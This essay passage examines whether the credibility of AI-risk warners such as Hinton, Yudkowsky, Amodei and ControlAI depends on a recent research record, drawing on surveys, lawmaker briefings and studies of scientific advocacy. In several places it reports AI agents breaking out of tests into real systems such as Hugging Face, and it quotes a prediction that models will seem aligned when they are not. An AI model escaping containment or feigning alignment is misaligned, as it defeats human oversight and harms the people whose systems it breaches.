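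Cantrill's objection applies to Yudkowsky as much as to Hinton, and more research on neural networks would not help either of them answer it. But it has a weakness. The RAND team left out AI experts because it wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop, and asked instead what abilities an AI would need to cause each disaster. Whether an AI will soon have those abilities is a separate question, and Hinton's knowledge does count there, so a full assessment needs both kinds of expert.

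The failed forecast is a fair reason to trust Hinton somewhat less about how AI will affect society. Suppose a listener thinks he is equally likely to be a good or a poor forecaster, and that good forecasters get 60% of bold predictions right and poor ones 20%. One miss lowers the chance that he is a good forecaster from 50% to 33%. That drop is noticeable but falls well short of Huang's verdict. Hinton can also point to successes. He told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that communicate with one another, "and it's all happened".

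By 2026 Hinton had been away from technical work for about three years, long enough for critics to call him out of date. Huang and Cantrill both wanted to undermine him, but neither mentioned his time away. Cantrill granted that Hinton is an expert on AI systems and complained only that interviewers let him speak about everything else. This is some evidence against the third premise, that a record must be recent. The evidence would be stronger if Huang and Cantrill were machine-learning researchers, who might notice sooner that a former colleague had fallen behind.

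### Similar demands under different names

Another way to test the value of a record is to compare appeals that ask for similar things but have different signatories. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction for scientists and other public figures to sign. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

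| | Extinction statement (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | An enforced worldwide halt |
| Names attached | Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio, and public figures such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Yudkowsky and Soares |
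| Certainty | Extinction is a risk | No probability given | Extinction is almost certain if anyone builds it |
| Policy detail | None | Two conditions for lifting the ban | A treaty, with force as a last resort |
| Supporting argument | None | Very little | A whole book |

Hinton and Bengio were the leading scientists behind both statements, so the statements had similar scientific prestige. Yet Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the three companies, signed the first and were not among the initial signatories of the second. A company can call extinction risk a priority and carry on as before, but the ban on superintelligence demanded by the second statement would end its main project. Hinton's and Bengio's support did not make that stronger demand acceptable to people who stood to lose by it.

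The 2025 statement is closer to the book. Both would stop work on superintelligence, and Bannon and Bengio supported both, though Bengio's praise for the book was cautious. But people can sign the statement if they put the risk of extinction at 5%, as the median AI researcher does, whereas accepting the book's thesis means thinking extinction almost certain. The statement is also calmer in tone, does not mention bombing data centres, and has many signatories rather than two authors. If researchers receive the statement more warmly, any of these differences could be the reason.

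A more basic problem with the comparison is that a statement of one or two sentences contains almost no argument, so readers can respond to little except the demand and the names. The book gives them a long argument from two men with little standing in machine learning.

In October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists made a narrower appeal, for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record when containment fails. Huang had already told Klein that if AI companies could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He and Hinton thus agree about much of the immediate problem, though Huang considers Hinton's forecasts worthless. Huang seems more hostile to predictions of extinction than to Hinton's advice in general.

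### The suspicion of self-interest

The people with the most recent technical experience mostly work for AI companies, so critics discount their warnings for other reasons. Andrew Ng, another well-known deep-learning researcher, suggested in October 2023 that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to win regulations that would hold back competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which did not fit Ng's theory. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, LeCun wrote that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but mistaken, and that a superiority complex led them to think only they should have the technology.

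Amodei has met this suspicion repeatedly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan falls far short of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests.

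The charge has some merit, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford audits more easily than a small rival. But the waiting period and the power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A cynic could reply that a leading company loses little from a delay that also applies to all its competitors. Amodei's technical knowledge does not help settle this, since nobody doubts that he understands the technology.

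Suspicion of a commercial motive can greatly weaken a warning from a well-informed speaker. Suppose a listener thinks Amodei would be as reliable as the discerning speaker if he had nothing to gain, but that commercial motives double his chance of warning when there is no danger, from 30% to 60%. The likelihood ratio of his warning then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the warning raises the listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 14% instead of 25%.

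Others are suspicious of AI executives in general. According to Hong, Huang thinks that AI leaders who warn of doomsday must have "ulterior reasons". Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun told Axios in May 2026 not to listen to chief executives, because they stand to gain if people think their products are powerful. LeCun meant warnings about job losses, but the same reasoning would apply to warnings about extinction. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls Amodei "Doomer Dario" and jokes that Anthropic's new investors cannot complain that he failed to warn them. But Hinton told her he was pleased that the company was warning people about its own technology.

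Huang's complaints are hard to reconcile. He says that alarmism damages the AI industry and that the industry's leaders spread it for their own ends. If warnings hurt business, an executive who gives one is speaking against his own interests, and listeners should trust him more. Both complaints can be true only if a warning harms the industry as a whole but helps the company that gives it. Huang's company depends on selling chips to AI developers, so his reassurances are open to the same suspicion of self-interest.

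Ordinary employees are harder to accuse of self-interest. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September, Dina reports, there were more than 1,300 signatories. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers and could lose money from a slowdown. As a group, they probably have more recent experience of frontier models than any other that has issued a warning. They argued that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected that account without accusing them of ignorance, and he supported some of their proposals, including independent safety auditors.

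Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic, announcing his decision in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the MIRI alumnus who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Within two days, lawmakers of both parties were calling for action, according to International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026).

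Hardly any of those readers can have known Coxon's work. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had published little under his own name. He reached so many people without a distinguished record because he had seen the newest models and had just given up a well-paid job. The timing also helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Some of those 100 million people may have read the posts without being convinced.

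Coxon's credibility may have peaked in the week he resigned, when he had given up his salary and his knowledge of Anthropic's models was still current.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Being an AI scientist may itself be a disadvantage with the general public. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items. Each item was rated from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The table shows four of the items.

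| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lower than the other two groups on all four measures. They were 0.26 points behind scientists in general on competence and 0.59 behind on trustworthiness. Americans seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject, but to have more doubts about their honesty or intentions. Walter and colleagues put most weight on unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored worst. Ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, though many more people had begun using AI.

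Opinions of AI scientists were less partisan than opinions of other scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. A prominent advocate could make these opinions more partisan. Hinton insulted Trump in the interview where he answered Huang, and some Republicans may now discount his warnings for reasons unrelated to AI.

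Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a group, and most respondents were probably thinking of the people who build AI rather than those who warn about it. The public might or might not extend its distrust to a scientist who speaks out against the technology. If people blame AI scientists for what AI does, Yudkowsky and Soares could gain credibility from never having built AI.

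## Whom lawmakers listen to

Lawmakers must decide whether to act on warnings about AI, and most know little more about the technology than other laypeople. The statements they sign, the witnesses they invite and the experts they quote in speeches are evidence of whom they believe. This evidence offers a rough test of two premises in the argument from current research: that audiences judge warnings partly by the speaker's standing, and that nothing else makes up for lacking a recent research record.

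### How ControlAI opens a meeting

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began asking lawmakers for meetings in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who leads this work, trained as an economist. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 people by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

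Most of them were much like Goldman's novice. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. A member of Parliament typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to check what a visitor says about neural networks.

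García Martínez begins with the 2023 extinction statement when she talks to lawmakers. She expected that if she simply told them AI poses an extinction risk, they would reply "How so?", and she thought that as an adviser at a campaign group, she lacked the authority to make that case convincingly on her own. She hands over the list of signatories, briefly explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers scan the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then explains how companies train AI models and why engineers do not fully understand the result.

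García Martínez is borrowing authority here. Her belief that lawmakers would give the same claim less weight if it came from her alone supports the first premise. Her account also counts against the fourth premise, because she found a way to get a hearing without a machine-learning record. The names are why a lawmaker accepts that the subject deserves 45 minutes, but García Martínez still has to explain it.

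Some lawmakers object that technology executives exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but answers that scientists without the same financial interest are also worried, that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to forfeit company shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. She thus presents Hinton's departure to lawmakers as a reason to believe him, though a machine-learning researcher might wonder how well he has kept up since 2023. None of the objections she describes is about a lack of recent papers. Lawmakers were more likely to doubt that governments could control the technology, or to assume that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous.

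García Martínez also advises against sounding too sure. People constantly try to influence members of Parliament, so she thinks members are less impressed by confidence than by advocates who say how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their expertise. If she is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty may hurt them more in Parliament than their lack of publications.

### What the signatures are worth

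Lawmakers are usually too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez judges her briefings by what they do afterwards. ControlAI asks them to put their names to a public statement. In the first phase, about one in three of those she met agreed. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, extends the account to 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, of which 126 were with lawmakers themselves and 14 with staff only. By then the statement had more than 100 supporters. The number had passed 125 by July, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

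Lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement even though staffers and members of Parliament had told the group at the start that nobody would sign one containing the word "extinction". The statement is easier to sign than that word suggests, because a lawmaker can agree with all of it while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. Its first sentence says only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not the risk is real. It then praises specialised AI, asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

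The statement also falls well short of calling for a halt. ControlAI has since pressed its supporters to back a prohibition on superintelligence, and some have called for one in Parliament. ControlAI can still cite Hinton and Bengio in support of a prohibition, but not the three company heads. When García Martínez relies on other people's authority to argue that AI is dangerous, that authority does not automatically extend to her preferred remedy.

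Supporters also have other reasons to sign. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admitted could be an existential threat. She also complained that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models, and said success would include serious investment in British AI. Someone who mainly wants Britain to have its own AI industry could sign the same statement as someone who wants to stop superintelligence.

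ControlAI's first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, and after that lawmakers began to introduce their colleagues. ControlAI had Hinton's and Bengio's names from its first meeting, so eminent scientists were not enough to make signing feel safe. It had no list of other politicians at first, but did by the time growth sped up. A trusted colleague who knows nothing about AI can therefore also make up for an advocate's lack of standing. But that colleague's signature is poor evidence about the danger itself, because a lawmaker who signs after seeing others do so adds little independent judgement.

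Two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom writes as lgonza, wrote the fullest outside assessment of ControlAI's campaign. They report that it had 125 supporters after 16 months, with about three staff working on the British Parliament, and they compare it with eight other campaigns. The table compares ControlAI with three of the eight, using monthly rates calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | Aim | Lawmakers signed up | Duration in months | Average per month |
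|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |

ControlAI did well for a small team with an unfamiliar subject. The Big Ask recruited MPs faster, but it had well over a hundred staff, about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, and it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. The campaign ended with an Act of Parliament, which ControlAI has yet to achieve.

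Calling the assessment "outside" overstates its independence. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. lgonza and the co-author disclose all this. Their campaign figures also come largely from ControlAI, so the assessment is mostly an analysis of self-reported results.

They calculate that about 48.5% of lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, puts the figure at about one in two. Both figures leave out everyone who ignored the invitation. Lawmakers who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI are probably more curious or worried about it than their colleagues. The 125 supporters are about 9% of lawmakers in the four legislatures. The increase from one in three to nearly one in two could reflect García Martínez's growing skill,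 the influence of colleagues who had already signed, or alarming news about AI.

Some lawmakers signed by email or before a meeting began. If each of the roughly 160 meetings that ControlAI reported was with one lawmaker who had not yet signed, a success rate of 48.5% would give about 78 supporters. The other 47 or so would have signed without being briefed first. This rough estimate suggests that a list of names and a short text were sometimes enough to get a lawmaker to sign.

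Nobody knows how many would have signed if García Martínez had begun with her own claim about extinction. ControlAI could find out by choosing between the two openings at random before each meeting. Suppose the list of signatories raises the success rate from a third to a half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, ControlAI would need this many lawmakers for each opening:

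*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (⅓ × ⅔ + ½ × ½) ÷ (½ − ⅓)² ≈ 133*

Miotti reports that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026, slightly more than the experiment would have needed. Campaigners may reasonably be unwilling to open half their briefings in a way they expect to fail. But without such a comparison, the only evidence that borrowed authority works is one experienced adviser's judgement.

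Most of ControlAI's supporters also have little power over government policy. A lawmaker who signs the warning is willing to be publicly associated with it, but that is a long way from changing the law. According to lgonza, official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or other organisations favourable to the industry, and about one with ControlAI. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared.

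### Whom Sanders consulted and whom he quoted

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has come closer than any other prominent American politician to adopting AI risk advocates' demands. Before 2026, he had already warned in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, and mentioned a public discussion he had held with Hinton. In February 2026 he went to California to question people in the industry, and met Yudkowsky and other researchers in Berkeley.

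In *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) told the Senate on 25 February that "researchers in California", whom he did not name, had compared the AI companies to people building a plane while flying it. He cited "many experts, including the godfather of AI, Dr. Geoffrey Hinton" for the claim that humans could lose control of AI. He also named several technology leaders, including Hassabis, Amodei and Musk, mostly for their predictions about jobs and the speed of change. He told his colleagues that he was not a computer scientist and had failed physics in college.

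The table sets out whom Sanders heard from and whom he cited on four occasions in 2026.

| Occasion | People he heard from | Authorities he cited |
|---|---|---|
| California visit and Senate speech, February | Yudkowsky and other researchers | Hinton, company leaders, unnamed researchers |
| Panel at the Capitol, April | Tegmark, Krueger, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan | Hassabis, the 2023 extinction statement |
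| Announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence, early September | | The companies' own pledges and admissions |
| Private briefing for senators, September | Hinton, Tegmark, Cotra | Coxon's resignation post, "leading experts in the world" |

The April panel included Tegmark, Krueger and two Chinese specialists, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs a national committee on AI governance. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four, though invited as experts in their own right, discussed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction and thought such warnings were not overstated. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse higher. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, a later release from his Senate office, Sanders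 cited the panel's warnings and urged the US and Chinese governments to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

By September, Sanders could also cite a company insider. In a letter inviting other senators to a private meeting, he pointed them to Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

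Hinton and Tegmark spoke at Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing on 16 September alongside Cotra, who had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that nobody from a leading AI company was due to speak, and contrasted the guest list with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where technology executives discussed what rules they could accept. Cotra's inclusion suggests that a senator may value direct knowledge of a recent incident as much as a long list of papers.

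Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* in the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that Hinton warned as he left the closed session at the Capitol that perhaps a year remained to set limits on AI. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark had just briefed the senators himself and has campaigned on the subject for years, so he is not a neutral judge of their response.

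A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill is very close to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, except that it doesn't threaten to use force abroad.

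Yet instead of citing them, or even Hinton, Sanders justified it by pointing to the industry's own conduct. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, and pledges by all three to stop or delay development if safety fell behind. An earlier letter from his office had used the same pledges to accuse the companies of betraying their commitments. Like the reluctant speaker in the earlier example, the companies had good reason to keep quiet, so senators could take their admissions seriously without trusting any campaigner.

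Sanders's choice of authorities is some evidence for the first premise. He evidently expected other senators to take Hinton more seriously than Yudkowsky, or at least to recognise his name. He makes the same choice in writing. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his Senate office, introduces Hinton by his Nobel Prize and Bengio as the world's most cited living scientist. The bill he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop AI data centres from being built begins with warnings from both men and from company heads.

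This pattern has less flattering explanations. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and quoting their own words against them is good politics. He had also known Hinton for longer. But neither explanation suggests that Sanders discounted Yudkowsky. He sought Yudkowsky's views, and seven months later proposed much of what Yudkowsky had been demanding. Someone else may have persuaded him, since Tegmark's institute had called for a ban in 2025. Still, lawmakers can learn from one person and quote another, so an advocate's absence from their speeches doesn't prove that they ignored the advocate.

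Sanders heard from the industry as well as its critics. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that he met Altman privately for an hour in June to discuss public ownership of AI. Advocates and executives both had access to his office, whereas ControlAI lacked that kind of access in London.

### Witnesses and the book

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He introduced himself by citing his former job at OpenAI and said he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. He did not mention papers, but these details gave the senators a reason to think he understood the industry and a reason to trust him.

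Kokotajlo, however, had left OpenAI more than two years before and could no longer see how its researchers worked. He therefore twice quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent researcher at the company who works on making its models more capable. In the first quotation, Selsam said he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage properly with the models' responses. In the second, he predicted that models would increasingly seem aligned even when they were not. Kokotajlo quoted Selsam for his current experience rather than his fame. Advocates who have left technical work can apparently fill this gap by quoting people who still do it, provided that insiders are willing to speak publicly.

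Kokotajlo's two recommendations were also more modest than a halt. He asked for much greater transparency, complaining that METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. He also wanted companies to spend perhaps 10% of their computing power on AI research and development instead of around half. One viewer of the testimony said that Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was interested in making AI companies legally liable for harm. The viewer agreed with Kokotajlo that liability would not be enough. Hawley was evidently willing to let Kokotajlo testify, but seems to have had a different solution in mind.

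Canada offers a closer test, because a House of Commons committee invited Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, to testify in late 2025. Miotti reports also appearing at the hearings, along with Tegmark, Krueger, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Connor Leahy, another advocate who works with ControlAI. Bourgon's lack of a deep-learning record did not keep him out. But the hearings followed months of work by ControlAI's one employee in Canada, who met about 100 lawmakers, so persistence may have mattered more than any witness's reputation. An invitation also shows only that a committee wanted to hear someone, possibly a witness it expected to reject.

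Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress. He publicly associated himself with two authors who had no standing in machine learning, though the title may have appealed to him as much as their reasoning. MIRI said in late 2025 that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. García Martínez's rule about polite politicians applies here, since private praise commits a politician to nothing. MIRI acknowledged that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action. Sherman's gesture is only one case, but it is better evidence because it was public.

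Yudkowsky's warning got a very different reaction in the White House press room in 2023. The day after *TIME* published his article, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert at MIRI was predicting the death of everyone on Earth, and people in the room laughed. Few of them can have known whether Yudkowsky had published research on neural networks, and Doocy had just called him an expert, so they were probably laughing at the prediction and Doocy's deadpan delivery.

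Three and a half years later, Sanders could invite senators to an hour's discussion of much the same danger. Hinton, who was still at Google when the press room laughed, may explain some of the change, but AI had also become far more capable, and agents had broken into real companies' systems. Reporters who covered Sanders's briefing attributed the alarm to those incidents and to warnings from people inside AI companies. Nobody knows how the same senators would have received Yudkowsky in September 2026 or Hinton in March 2023.

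### Officials who reject the warnings

Warnings from people with stronger credentials had not yet led to a federal law on AI. In August 2026, Salon ran an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026). In September, after Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for failing to act even on insiders' warnings. A week later, Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, still saw little sign of imminent action. If weak credentials had been the main obstacle, warnings from Nobel laureates, company heads and their employees should have overcome it.

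Some officials object to the warnings for reasons that a stronger research record would not address. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders's April panel for including scientists from China. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet President Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too. A May article from The Hill, reposted as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described him as one of the few federal lawmakers taking up the cause of people whom critics call "doomers", while both parties had embraced competition with China. An official who believes that a pause would let China win has a reason to oppose it even if the warning is correct.

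Some critics treat everyone who warns about AI risk as part of a single hostile camp. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say that doomers want regulation that would favour Anthropic. On this view, the more closely an advocate has worked with Anthropic, the less officials should trust them, so recent technical experience could be a disadvantage. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI fairness nonprofit, told the newspaper that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it.

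These officials can cite experts too. The Inquirer says that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, so a politician who wants to dismiss Yudkowsky or Hinton can find plenty of researchers to quote. When well-qualified people disagree, credentials settle little for politicians, who can choose the experts who support the policy they already prefer.

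President Trump's position is the clearest example of how a warning can fail no matter who gives it. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reported in September that Trump wanted to accelerate AI while the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The executives' knowledge and the apparent cost of a slowdown to their own businesses did not persuade him.

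Other Republicans have been willing to act on a different danger, catastrophic risks from AI involving biological or nuclear threats. Senator Ted Cruz said in September that he was working on legislation about these risks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Semafor reported. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft. Cruz does not have to believe in superintelligence to support such a bill, because he already knows what a pathogen or a nuclear weapon can do.

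## Whether moving from research to advocacy costs credibility

A scientist who leaves research to campaign both takes up advocacy and stops publishing, and either change could reduce their credibility. Social scientists have often measured the effect of advocacy on credibility, mostly using fictional climate scientists. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of stopping publishing, so it has to be estimated from how much credibility an advocate's published work had earned them before they stopped.

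### What advocacy costs scientists in other fields

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of his Facebook posts. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* explains that some participants read that he was a climate scientist and others that he was a television station's chief meteorologist. The post promoted an interview Wilson had given, and its six versions ranged from a report that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million to a demand for a specific policy.

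Participants found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he reported new evidence. He kept his credibility even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, as one of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Only his call for more nuclear power stations made him less credible, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes that loss as slight.

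This was a mild test, because participants saw a post about an interview but not the interview itself, and they rated all six versions as more scientific than political. Kotcher's team published the results in 2017. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reported a follow-up in which Wilson made more demanding proposals. The researchers gave 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another also proposed a law to warn the public, for example with signs about hand washing. The most controversial version proposed a law to regulate or compel people, such as one requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

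The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the danger. The figures come from *Correction* (2019), in which Beall and colleagues fixed errors in their data. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Topic | Law to warn the public | Law to regulate or compel |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
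| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

A halt to the development of superintelligence most resembles compulsory flu shots, because governments would have to force people to comply. But compulsion and controversy do not fully explain why Wilson lost credibility. In a pre-test, other participants rated the flu law 4.10 out of 5 for controversy and the stricter climate law 3.82, yet the climate law did not hurt his credibility. The two laws differed more in how they affected readers' views of his motives. Readers of the flu proposal were less inclined to believe that he wanted to serve the public or give impartial information, while readers of the climate proposal showed no significant change in either belief. Beall and colleagues did not vary these beliefs directly, so people may have doubted his motives because they already found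 him less credible. Still, advocates of a halt probably lose the least credibility with audiences who believe they are trying to protect the public.

### When a scientific journal takes sides

Partisan advocacy can do much more damage. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed responses from the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

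Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Wilson's loss over compulsory flu shots was only about 0.27 standard deviations. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement changed few minds about either candidate.

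Trust in scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations among Trump supporters. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed Zhang's data but did not repeat the experiment on new people. It confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that this spread to other scientists. A separate study, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, did find that such endorsements reduced trust in science, especially among conservatives.

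Individual scientists can also lose credibility by being partisan. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. Results were similar in a second sample of 2,000. The researchers also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. Fear of losing credibility may therefore keep more scientists quiet than the actual penalty warrants.

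Zhang suggests that advocating a policy damages credibility less than telling people how to vote. If so, advocating a halt is relatively safe, because the idea is not tied to one party and both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon want one. That could change if the public came to associate a halt mainly with Sanders's bill, and opposition to it with President Trump. An advocate who endorsed candidates based on their positions on AI would take a risk closer to the one *Nature* took.

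The loss of trust also depends on how surprising the advocacy is. The endorsement reduced trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who were already sure *Nature* had endorsed someone. An audience that has known Yudkowsky as a campaigner for years will learn little about him from his next appeal, while a respected laboratory scientist who suddenly starts campaigning could lose more credibility. But if the scientist's warning goes against their own interests, the surprise can make it more persuasive.

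### Protest and personal example

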